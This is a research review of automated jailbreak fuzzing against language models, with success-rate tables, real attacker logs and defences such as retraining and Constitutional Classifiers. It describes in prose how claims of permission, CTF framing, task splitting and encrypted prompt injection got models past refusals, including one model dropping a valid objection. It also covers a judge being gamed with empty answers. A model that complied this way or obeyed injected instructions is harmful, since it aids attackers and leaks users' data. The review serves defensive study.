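The results from *PAPILLON* with different query budgets allow a rough check of the formula. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be the square of the chance of 50, and the chance of 150 would be the cube. The table uses the success rate measured at 50 queries to predict the rates at 100 and 150, in percent.

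| Target | 50 queries, measured | 100 queries, predicted | 100 queries, measured | 150 queries, predicted | 150 queries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 | 93 | 90 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 79 | 80 | 90 | 78 |
| Gemini Pro | 60 | 84 | 82 | 94 | 68 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38 | 62 | 58 | 76 | 64 |

The predictions are close at 100 queries but too high for all four models at 150. The fall in Gemini Pro's rate from 82% to 68% must reflect differences between runs, since extra queries can't undo a success. With about 50 questions, a gap that size could be due to chance. The general pattern still suggests that difficult questions remain after attacks succeed on the easier ones.

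Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method published in December 2024, applies best-of-N sampling to random changes in a request's text, such as its capitalisation. The success rate rises with the number of attempts according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

*N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. In an invented example where *a* is 4.6 and *b* is 0.5, the success rate is 1% with one attempt, 63% with 100 and 86% with 1,000. Independent attempts with a 1% chance each would also give 63% after 100, but more than 99.9% after 1,000. One would expect the slower rise if some requests are much harder than others.

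A power law lets a developer estimate from a few hundred attempts what an attacker might achieve with many thousands. The estimate is useful only if the power law continues to hold and the attacker keeps using the same method. The attacker could do better by adapting the prompts, or much worse if their account is suspended.

### What happened when other teams ran the same fuzzers

The developers of the newer tools all ran the original LLM-Fuzzer, under its earlier name GPTFuzzer, as a baseline. The table compares some of their results with those Yu and colleagues reported for their own tool.

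| Tested by | Target | Queries per question | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Up to 500 | 90 |
| *PAPILLON* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Up to 100 | 38 |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Up to 100 | 30 |
| *PAPILLON* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Up to 100 | 88 |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 on average | 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Up to 25 | 52 |
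| Goel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 on average | 28 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 25 | 5 |

The smaller budget may explain much of the drop on Llama. The differences on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are harder to explain, because both teams used HarmBench questions and similar average budgets. Goel and colleagues shared one budget across all the questions and gave the old fuzzer some of their own improvements, such as dropping questions once the model had answered them. The two teams also used different judges and may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5.

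Even with those improvements, the limit of 4,000 queries put LLM-Fuzzer at a disadvantage in the comparison on GPT-4o. It tested each template on every question still unanswered, and 144 of the 200 questions remained at the end. It would therefore have tested no more than about 28 templates. LLM-Fuzzer normally starts with 77 human-written templates, so it would have run out of queries before trying a variant of each. With five times as many queries, its success rate rose from 28% to 69%.

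Shen and colleagues also reran TurboFuzzLLM, and their results don't show the large advantage its developers reported. Over the twelve open models, the best five TurboFuzzLLM templates covered an average of 83.9% of the questions, while the best five from the older fuzzer covered 89.1%. They ran every fuzzer for 100 rounds and tried each new template on all 520 questions. This removes most of the benefit of abandoning bad templates early, which was TurboFuzzLLM's most important improvement.

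TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 of 50 separate questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with up to 100 queries for each, while the older fuzzer succeeded on 15. TemplateFuzz succeeded on 47, but it had an advantage because it could edit the chat template.

Teams presenting a competing tool did all these reruns, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Some other baselines were clearly at a disadvantage. *PAPILLON* gave GCG, an attack that uses a model's internals to build a string of characters, 100 queries instead of the 500 in the original study, and acknowledges that this probably lowered GCG's results. Goel and colleagues took many of their comparison figures from HarmBench's paper, where the attacks did not run under the same 4,000-query limit.

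### Errors by the judges

*PAPILLON* shows how much a weak judge can lower a fuzzer's success rate. When only the RoBERTa classifier guided the search, the final success rate on GPT-4 was 40%. Since RoBERTa doesn't compare answers with questions, the search often stopped at an answer that the stricter final judge would reject. Adding GPT-3.5 as a second judge during the search raised the final rate to 80%.

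Thirty volunteers then checked the second judge's scores. They agreed that all 166 prompts scoring 8 or more out of 10 were successful jailbreaks. This is good evidence that high scores were rarely false alarms, but the volunteers checked only three prompts with lower scores, so the test can't show how many real jailbreaks the judge missed.

TemplateFuzz judges answers with a list of keywords. Shen and colleagues compared the list with human labels on 520 answers and report that it caught 92.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 8.0% of other answers. These error rates are uncertain because they are inconsistent with the reported overall accuracy of 88.3%. Accuracy would have to lie between 92.0%, the share of other answers correctly passed, and 92.7%.

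If 8% of failed attempts were wrongly counted as successes, the 90.5% average for single templates would change little, because missed jailbreaks would more than offset the false alarms. But in a search that stops at the first success, the same error rate would produce at least one false success in 50 failed attempts about 98% of the time.

The actual false-alarm rate must have been much lower on some answers. In the test of 50 questions, the older fuzzer made up to 50 queries per question and succeeded on only eight questions. If the same keyword list judged those answers, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 300. Altered chat templates may produce stranger answers that are harder to classify, so TemplateFuzz's own false-alarm rate could still be higher. A human check of its 47 successes would show how many were false alarms.

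Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on MD-Judge without a large human check. They argue that comparisons between methods should still be sound because the same judge scored every method. This holds only if the judge makes similar errors on each method's answers. For example, a fuzzer that rewrites a request may change its meaning, and a judge that checks for unsafe content could count the answer as a success even if it no longer gives the attacker what they wanted.

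None of these judges tested whether harmful instructions would work in practice, so the rates also don't reflect any loss of accuracy like that measured by Nikolić and colleagues.

### Older targets and missing defences

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were nearly two years old when TriageFuzz appeared, so success on them is weak evidence of success on models that have since had more safety training. TemplateFuzz included Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models from 2025, but its open targets were mostly small, and half had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

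Model size alone is a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks. *PAPILLON* succeeded on 58% of questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100% for the ten-times-larger Llama-2-70B, and 64% for the newer Llama-3.3-70B. Differences in safety training probably matter more than the number of parameters.

Reported success rates may also depend on which results developers choose to publish. Goel and colleagues tested many more models than they report, but left out the other results because of "business constraints" and because those results added no new insights. They say their conclusions also hold for those models, but readers can't check this.

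Filters only partly reduced the success rates. Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta, cut the success rate of *PAPILLON* from 90% to 64% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 80% to 64% on GPT-4. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results, had little effect on GPT-4 but cut the rate on Gemini Pro from 82% to 58%. Using both defences cut the rate on GPT-4 to 52%.

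SmoothLLM also reduced TriageFuzz's success rate with 25 queries, from 94.5% to 68% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 70.5% on Llama-3-8B. Fluent prompts survive small spelling changes better than fragile strings of characters do, but these drops show that such changes still weaken them.

Prompts developed on one model often fail on another. *PAPILLON* reports that prompts successful on other models worked on GPT-4 only 6% to 16% of the time. An attacker who wanted a high success rate would have needed to develop prompts on GPT-4 itself, which would have given the provider a chance to notice the repeated attempts.

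### Prompt length and encodings

The prompts these fuzzers produced were far shorter than those in the long-context experiments. *PAPILLON* limited new templates to 200 tokens by default and to 300 in its longest test, with up to 100 more when it adapted an earlier template. On GPT-4, the success rate rose from 36% with a limit of 50 tokens to 78% with 100, then varied between 66% and 80% at higher limits with no clear trend. These limits cover too narrow a range to predict the success rate at 10,000 tokens.

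Goel and colleagues don't report the length of their prompts. TurboFuzzLLM can add text to either end of a template, but it has no operator that adds thousands of tokens of padding. TriageFuzz mostly rewrites phrases within a prompt, so it has no obvious way to reach such lengths either. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the altered chat template used about 25 tokens, compared with about 200 for an attack that changed the prompt.

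These tools make little use of encodings. *PAPILLON* avoids them because they make a prompt look unusual, but suggests ciphers as a future addition. TurboFuzzLLM's operators change wording and instructions but don't encode the question. TriageFuzz can obfuscate the phrases most likely to trigger refusal, but its published rates don't separate obfuscation from other kinds of rewriting. TemplateFuzz changes the formatting and leaves the question readable.

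TemplateFuzz comes closest to many-shot jailbreaking, because one of its five operators inserts invented messages before the answer. This operator was the most effective of the five when used alone on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its best template worked on 60% of questions. But the operator adds a short exchange about the request, whereas Anil and colleagues used up to 256 complete dialogues.

None of the four fuzzers was built to search contexts of many thousands of tokens. Their success rates are evidence about short prompts with disguised wording or altered formatting. A model that resisted every prompt they generated could still fail when the same request came after 70,000 tokens of invented dialogue.

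Cost is one reason to keep prompts short, but a developer could still afford to test longer ones. *PAPILLON* quotes a price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for ChatGPT. At that price, 100 prompts of 300 tokens cost six cents, while 100 prompts of 70,000 tokens would cost $14, or $700 if repeated for each of 50 questions, excluding the cost of the answers and the judge.

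## Fuzzing of commercial models and records of real attacks

Unit 42 fuzzed four models by making crude changes to the wording of a question, and all four let some of the prompts through. The results vary too much between topics for a single figure to summarise how well a model resists. Real attackers often succeed with simpler methods. In logs that security researchers described in 2026, attackers usually got a model to help by claiming to have permission.

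### How Unit 42's fuzzer works

Unit 42 published its study in March 2026. The fuzzer uses ideas from genetic algorithms, which are modelled on natural selection. A genetic algorithm scores a set of candidates, keeps the best ones, and alters or combines them to make the next generation.

For each harmful question, the team listed the topic word, some words for what the user wants to know or do, and some common English phrases unrelated to the question, meant to make it harder for a model to interpret. The fuzzer then made up to 50 random mutations to each prompt, each a small change such as adding a phrase, repeating the topic word, inserting a line break or deleting a word.

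The published tests seem to have involved little selection of prompts by how well they worked. Unit 42 suggests scoring prompts by the tone of the model's reply, but it made one set of 100 prompts per question and sent the same set to every model. The fuzzer therefore didn't adapt its prompts to each model's weaknesses. In this respect it is closer to the random fuzzing of Miller and colleagues than to LLM-Fuzzer, and a guided search might have found more successful prompts.

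### Results for four weapons

All four questions were about how to build a weapon. The targets, which Unit 42 doesn't name, were a closed model, two open models and an open content filter, all released in 2024 or 2025. A prompt counted as a success if the model's answer gave some of the ingredients or if the filter labelled the prompt harmless. The table gives the number of successes per 100 prompts.

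| Target | Explosive device | Incendiary weapon | Military munitions | Naval weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| Open model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Open model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

The closed model's average of about 30% is far from all four of its results. A tester who asked only about the explosive device would have reported 5%, and one who asked only about the naval weapon would have reported 90%. The topic also changes how the models rank. Open model 2 was four times as likely as the closed model to answer about the explosive device, but less likely to answer about the naval weapon.

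With 100 prompts per topic, these large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small ones could be. The closed model's five successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so its results for the explosive device and for munitions are not clearly different.

Unit 42 describes the topics as similar in meaning and concludes that testers should try several related terms. That is good advice, but the topics differ more than Unit 42 suggests. Few people could build a naval weapon at home, and the closed model may have treated the question as one about engineering or history. Its answer would still meet the loose success criterion. Unit 42's example of a success lists the main components of munitions, such as explosive fills and propellants, which an encyclopaedia might also list.

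The study gives no results for the four questions in their original wording. If the closed model would have answered the plain question about the naval weapon, the 90% figure reflects what the model was trained to refuse and is weak evidence of the effect of fuzzing.

### How many of the filter's misses were real

The filter did worst of all, but its results are also the hardest to interpret. If every kind of change is equally likely and the fuzzer makes all 50 changes, the prompt would grow by roughly 60 words, more than half of them from unrelated phrases. Some of these prompts may no longer ask for anything harmful. A filter that labels them harmless is arguably right, but the study counts each of those labels as a failure.

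Every target received the same 400 prompts, so the other results allow a rough check. Open model 2 gave information about ingredients in response to 182 of them, while the filter flagged only eight. Even if all eight were among those 182, the filter let through at least 174 of the 182 prompts (96%) that another model understood well enough to answer. Scrambled prompts may have inflated the total, but they don't fully explain the filter's failure.

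The filter may still have been unsuited to the test if, like Meta's Prompt Guard 2, it was not built to catch plain harmful questions. Unit 42 doesn't say what kind of filter it used or how often the filter flagged the original questions, so readers can't tell how much of the failure the rewording caused.

### Whether the results apply more widely

Unit 42 tested only one category of harm and tested the models without the applications that normally surround them. It acknowledges this but argues that the results are still realistic, because some organisations run open models with little extra protection or rely on a content filter as their main control.

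When Unit 42 began this work in 2024, it found similar rates for a release about four versions older from one of the same model families. Unit 42 says the comparison was not controlled, so it is only weak evidence that newer versions are no more robust. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has a commercial interest in showing that models are fragile, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests because Unit 42 did not name the models.

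Unit 42 also concludes that whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Its sample of one closed model and two open ones is too small to establish this, but a larger study by Cisco, which also sells security products, found wide differences among closed models alone. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Single prompts succeeded a few percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude models and about 18% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

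Success rates for the multi-turn attacks ranged from about 8% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode lowered its rate by more than 40 percentage points. Single-prompt attacks succeeded relatively often against Nova 2 Lite, so fuzzing it with one prompt at a time would have underestimated its resistance to multi-turn attacks.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

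Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use a model to write and run code on the user's computer, where they also leave a record of the user's prompts. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, analyses such records from people who used AI for fraud, hacking and vulnerability research. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

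Talos found no sophisticated encoding. The attackers mainly used five methods:

- claiming to own the target, or to have permission to attack it;
- describing the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws;
- splitting a task across several sessions and files;
- storing a claim of permission in files that the agent loads in every session;
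- replacing words that suggest an attack with neutral ones.

Claims of ownership were among the most common methods. Talos doesn't say how many logs or attackers it studied, or how often each method appeared or worked. It says most attackers got the models to comply, but without a total we can't calculate a success rate. The table gives the details Talos reports for five cases.

| Case | Recovered sessions | How the operator presented the work | How the model responded |
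|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | Not stated | Testing a home network | Built the basic tool, then objected |
| Bulk email | 5 | Writing to former users | Objected, then agreed |
| Tests of Brazilian websites | 64 | Authorised tests, or the operator's own site | Refused some tasks and did others |
| Access to private camera streams | 2, with over 4,200 actions | A hacking contest | Did most of the work |
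| Hephaestus, an automated attack system | Not stated | Small, neutrally worded tasks | Hardly ever objected |

In the bulk-email case, the model first warned that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his website. The model accepted this without evidence, wrote that "the ethical question evaporates" and made up an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

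This failure differs from the one that ciphers exploit. The model had understood the request and identified the problem, so training it to decode more kinds of text wouldn't have helped. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the failure looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization, because the model gave up a correct objection to be helpful.

Some refusals came too late, and others didn't stop the attacker. The model repeatedly objected to the traffic-flooding tool once its operator appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already written a working version. Another operator wanted to find flaws in apps that run inside Telegram, a messaging service. When the model refused, he switched to an uncensored model, one that lacks the usual refusals. An agent using that model later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

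### One intruder's thousand sessions

A separate set of logs came from a single attacker who kept his tools on a server he had broken into, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. The server's owner noticed, copied his files and gave them to OALABS, a malware research group. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, and they documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

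Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once. The attacker got past these blocks by claiming to be running an authorised security exercise. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often recognised that these requests didn't fit an authorised test, but he eventually got a list of suggestions that included extortion.

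Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions is a rate of at most about 1%, but this isn't a refusal rate for harmful requests, because in some sessions the attacker asked for nothing harmful. In one, he had Claude improve his CV, which contained his real name. The logs also come from one person, who may have kept using the same excuse because it had worked before.

Clark (2026), in *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing*, also reports that attackers disguise requests for exploits as capture-the-flag exercises or security research. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, another company that sells security tools.

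### Why a plain claim can be enough

Security testers and criminals often ask models for the same help. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A model usually can't check whether a user owns a server, so it must either help some users who lie about this or refuse many honest testers.

Suppose 100 people ask for help testing a server and all say they have permission, but five are lying. The claim doesn't help the model tell them apart. Refusing everyone would stop the five attackers but also turn away 95 legitimate testers. It would be better to verify permission outside the conversation, for example by asking the user to prove control of the server.

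A developer can refuse nearly all requests that few people have a good reason to make, such as those for instructions for chemical weapons, with little effect on honest users. Logs of computer crime are therefore a poor guide to how well a false claim would work for other kinds of harm. In the *FuzzLLM* tests of 2023, claims of special permission, used alone, worked on GPT-4 only 4% of the time.

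Splitting a task exploits a different weakness, which single-prompt fuzzing would probably miss. Hephaestus divided its attacks among more than a dozen agents and 15 sets of instructions, and no agent had the whole objective. Each request could look harmless on its own. A fuzzer that judges one answer at a time would record no failure, even if the answers together formed a complete attack. To detect this, a tester would have to judge the combined result, and a provider would have to compare requests across sessions.

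### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

Encoding may still work even though it is absent from the Talos logs. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that hides instructions with strong encryption and supplies the key. A capable model can often decode a simple cipher just by processing the text, but it has to run a program to decrypt strong encryption. The hidden instructions then appear as the program's output, which, according to Adversa, the model trusts more than text from a web page.

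A filter that only classifies text can't decrypt the instructions, even though it has the key, because it doesn't run code. The proofs of Ball and colleagues rely on puzzles that a fast filter has no time to solve, whereas decryption with a known key takes little computing. A developer could apply a second check to the program's output, where the instructions are in plain text.

Adversa demonstrated a prompt injection against Grok. A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions. Grok decrypts and follows them, sending the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. The user doesn't have to click anything and gets no warning.

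The jailbreak of Gemini produced information about building a weapon, which Gemini normally withholds. Gemini also encrypted its answer before displaying it, so a filter that checked only the visible text would have missed the harmful content. A modified version of the attack also revealed Gemini's standing instructions.

Adversa doesn't say how many attempts it made or how many succeeded. It also doesn't say whether a simpler encoding would have got past the same filters, so the strong encryption may not have been necessary. These were demonstrations by a company that sells protection for AI agents, and it doesn't report any use of the method by criminals.

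Adversa reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it didn't reply to two further messages in August. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, eleven weeks after reporting it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), which cites reporting by Ars Technica, also says Grok was still leaking data.

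Adversa didn't report the Gemini attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the attack worked much less often on Gemini. Adversa can't tell whether Google changed its filters, its models or both, and the change may have been unrelated to this attack.

### What the laboratories count

AI laboratories are better placed than outsiders to measure which jailbreak methods people use, because they have records from many more users, including some whose attempts failed. Anthropic's published figures cover methods of cyberattack rather than jailbreak methods. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods for attacking computer systems.

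Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* gives the total as 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. But the catalogue mainly describes what attackers do to their victims, such as stealing passwords, and isn't designed to record how they persuaded a model to help. Two attackers who stole passwords in the same way would fall into the same category even if one had used a cipher to get the model's help and the other had lied to it.

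The 832 accounts are also a selected group. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, then kept only those with enough detail to analyse. An attacker whose disguise worked against both the safeguards and the investigators would not be among them.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individual cases in detail. The company disrupted the activity between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The only case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models was one of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This may be because those models are better protected, because fewer people had access to them, or because their misuse went undetected.

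No laboratory seems to have published a count of the jailbreak methods that appear in real misuse. Such a count would show how well each method works only if it included failed attempts.

### What the logs leave out

Prompt logs are good evidence of what a particular attacker typed and how the model replied. If the attackers Talos studied had used ciphers, the encoded text would probably be in their logs. The logs also include refusals and changes of tactic, which a list of successful attacks would omit.

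The logs Talos found are poor evidence of how common each method is. Talos found them because their owners had made mistakes, and more careful attackers may use different methods. People who gave up after one refusal may also have left too little for researchers to notice, which would make the logs overstate how often attackers succeed. The logs also came mostly from coding agents, so they may not represent people who use an ordinary chat window.

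Attackers may also have left out encoding simply because they didn't need it. Suppose a false claim takes one minute to write and works half the time, while a cipher takes an hour to prepare and works 90% of the time. The false claim takes an average of two minutes per success and the cipher about 67. If better training reduced the success rate of false claims to 1%, they would take 100 minutes per success, and the cipher would be the better choice. Using an uncensored model that could do the same work might be faster than either.

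People use encoding when they have a reason to. Bozdemir and Bertollo's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a ten-day contest in which 217 active players tried to defeat AI systems in 11 challenges. Encoding tricks and changes of format were among the most effective tactics. Of the players, 98.2% solved the first challenge, but only 34.1% solved the last. They were competing for points against defences designed to be hard to beat, whereas the attackers in the Talos logs could often get what they wanted by lying.

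## Whether fuzzing leads to safer models and filters

Retraining a model on the jailbreaks a fuzzer finds can make the same fuzzer much less effective against it. It is less clear how well the retrained model resists other attacks, because few studies test this. Some studies also don't check whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's filters, which are trained on large numbers of generated and altered prompts, have held up well in thousands of hours of human testing, but automated searches have since got past them.

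### From a find to a repair

A developer first has to confirm that a jailbreak found by fuzzing is real, because the automatic judge that flagged the answer may be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked such judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that their performance often fell to near chance on unfamiliar models and attacks. Training a model to refuse harmless prompts may only increase false refusals.

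The next step is to work out which part of the system failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a tester's report of an apparent universal jailbreak of Anthropic's filters. The output filter had flagged the harmful content, but a fault in the surrounding software, which retraining the filter would not have fixed, let up to 128 more tokens through.

Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to remove than duplicate software crashes. A software tester can group crashes by the line of code that failed, but a jailbreak leaves no such trace, and two templates that look different may exploit the same weakness. TurboFuzzLLM drops a question once the model has answered it, but it can still collect near-copies of a template.

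The developer can then retrain the model, update a filter or change a threshold, and test the system again. Repeating the attacks that fuzzing found shows whether the fix works on them. The developer also needs new attacks to check whether the fix works more widely, and harmless requests to check whether the system now handles those worse.

### Retraining on TurboFuzzLLM's finds

Goel and colleagues tried such a repair on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They collected 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken it, paired each with a safe answer that Gemma had written to the same question, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They then ran the fuzzer again on 200 HarmBench questions, with a limit of 4,000 queries, and tested the old templates on 100 questions from JailbreakBench.

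| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New search: questions answered (%) | 100 | 26 |
| New search: average queries per success | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| New search: templates that worked | 30 | 26 |
| Old templates: questions answered with any template (%) | 100 | 35 |
| Old templates: questions answered with the best five (%) | 98 | 30 |
| Old templates: questions answered with the best one (%) | 75 | 16 |

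The new search is the better test because the fuzzer had to find templates that worked on the retrained model. But it used the same mutation operators and questions, and the training data already contained a successful prompt for each question.

The fuzzer still found almost as many working templates after the repair as before, but each one got the model to answer an average of only two new questions, down from nearly seven. A larger budget would probably have raised the 26%.

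The test with the old templates gives little evidence about new attacks, since 971 of the training prompts combined those templates with the same 100 questions. Even after this training, the templates worked on 35 of the questions.

Goel and colleagues don't report how the retrained Gemma model handled harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have scored zero in both tests. Every training example was an attack paired with a safe answer, so Gemma may have become more likely to refuse any long or elaborate prompt.

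Results for another model in the same study show that adversarial training can give only narrow protection. The HarmBench team had trained this model, R2D2, against the character-string attack GCG. Variants of GCG succeeded on at most 0.5% of questions, and human-written jailbreaks on 5.2%. Two attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt succeeded on 57.5% and 76.5%, and TurboFuzzLLM on 99.5%. The attacks had different query budgets, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

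More varied training prompts might give broader protection. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan and colleagues described an earlier method that searches for many different kinds of adversarial prompt. They reported that fine-tuning models on the prompts it found made them safer.

### Unit 42's claim about AI judges

Unit 42 published *Auditing the Gatekeepers* on 10 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The report is about what it calls AI judges, language models that approve or reject another model's output. It says that a fuzzer called AdvJudge-Zero got past these judges 99% of the time. It adds that retraining them on the examples the fuzzer found can cut the rate to "near zero", but gives no data from a repeat test.

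Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, give fuller results for the same tool. Their judges had to say "yes" or "no" to whether an answer to a question was correct. The fuzzer looked for short strings of ordinary-looking text that would turn a correct "no" into a "yes", using the gap

*F* = *z*ₙₒ − *z*ᵧₑₛ

where each *z* is the score the judge gives that word before converting its scores into probabilities. If *F* is 2, "no" is about seven times as likely as "yes". A string that lowers *F* by 3 brings it to −1, and "yes" becomes nearly three times as likely as "no".

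Unit 42 says the tool interacts with a judge only as a user would, but most users can't see these scores. A developer can run this search on its own judge more easily than an outsider.

The larger problem with Unit 42's claim is that these judges marked answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. Li and colleagues say they did not try to bypass safety filters. The same weakness may well exist in filters, but their results don't measure it.

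The headline rates also come from tests in which the fuzzer's string replaced the answer altogether. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, the judge accepted the string more than 90% of the time. When the string followed a real wrong answer, the rate fell to between 27.5% and 58.1% for judges based on Llama, and to 23% or less for those based on Qwen and Gemma. The lower rates are more relevant to filters, because someone trying to get harmful text past a filter has to keep the text.

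Li and colleagues retrained three judges in two ways. In the first, they drew examples at random from the strings the fuzzer had found. In the second, they sorted the strings into nine classes and gave each class equal weight. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers the judges accepted, both with strings from the training pool and with strings found on other model families.

| Judge | Strings | Before | Random examples | Balanced examples |
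|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | Training pool | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Omni-Judge | Other families | 30.4 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Training pool | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Other families | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Training pool | 99.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Other families | 98.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Near zero" accurately describes the results for strings in the training pool. It also holds on unfamiliar strings for Qwen3-30B, but not for Omni-Judge. Random examples made Omni-Judge immune to the strings in its training pool but slightly worse on unfamiliar ones.

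The nearest equivalent of a false refusal here is a judge rejecting a correct answer. After either kind of retraining, all three judges still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers.

To test the repair, Li and colleagues also ran the search again on two of the retrained judges. It failed in all 50 attempts on Omni-Judge and all 807 on Qwen3-30B, though 50 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. They also collected 3,954 new strings by running the fuzzer on two other models. These worked on Omni-Judge 12.25% of the time after balanced retraining, compared with about 31% after random retraining. The same fuzzer produced all of these strings, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

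Results on an exploit that the fuzzer had not found give some evidence of wider protection. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as a judge to reward a small model for correct answers in mathematics. In many of the 20 training runs, the small model drifted towards submitting empty answers because the judge often accepted them. The small model submitted empty answers 11,594 times with the original judge and 74 times with the retrained one.

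### Why duplicates can spoil a repair

Omni-Judge's pool held 265 strings, but 230 of them came from just two of the nine classes, and the five rarest classes had at most two strings each. A random sample would therefore contain mostly near-copies of the same two tricks.

Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on several small selections from the pool. The table shows how it then performed on strings from other model families.

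| Strings used for retraining | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each from a different class | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 4.0 | 100 |
| 20, chosen in a similar way | 12.5 | 100 |
| 50, of which two classes supplied 41 | 99.9 | 100 |
| The 10 that had worked on the most prompts | 98.2 | 100 |

Retraining on ten varied strings worked far better than retraining on the ten most successful ones, which left the judge much worse than before, when it had accepted 30.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but the gap is very large. The judge retrained on five strings had a different fault and rejected about one correct answer in six.

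Sorting the strings by hand-written rules mattered too. When the team used two automatic clustering methods instead, the retrained judge accepted at least 96% of wrong answers. Sorting would be harder for the developer of a jailbreak fuzzer, since whole scenarios are more difficult to classify than short strings.

### Filters trained on generated prompts

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use generated attacks from the start, without waiting for a fuzzer to find a failure. Sharma and colleagues trained them as follows:

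1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with buying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training wrote questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Other software translated and paraphrased this material, applied known jailbreak techniques to it and combined these changes.
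4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new ones, including long-context and multi-turn attacks.
5. The team fine-tuned an input filter and an output filter on the results, adding a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

The second step provides something like a fuzzer's seeds, and the next two provide its mutations. If a new threat appears, the developer can add a category to the constitution and generate new training data.

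To counter obfuscation, the input filter is trained to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output filter sees only the answer and could miss a coded one. Long prompts are less of a problem for the output filter. Many-shot jailbreaking can weaken the model's refusals, but the output filter can still catch the harmful answer.

Anthropic tested several versions of the system in different ways. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 public test.

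| Version | Test | Result | Effect on ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 hours of red-teaming | No one got all ten answers in even half the detail of an unprotected model | Much higher refusals than later versions | – |
| 2025 refined version | Automated tests with unseen jailbreaks | Refused over 95%, against 14% without filters | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% more |
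| 2025 public test | About 3,700 hours in seven days | One universal jailbreak | – | – |
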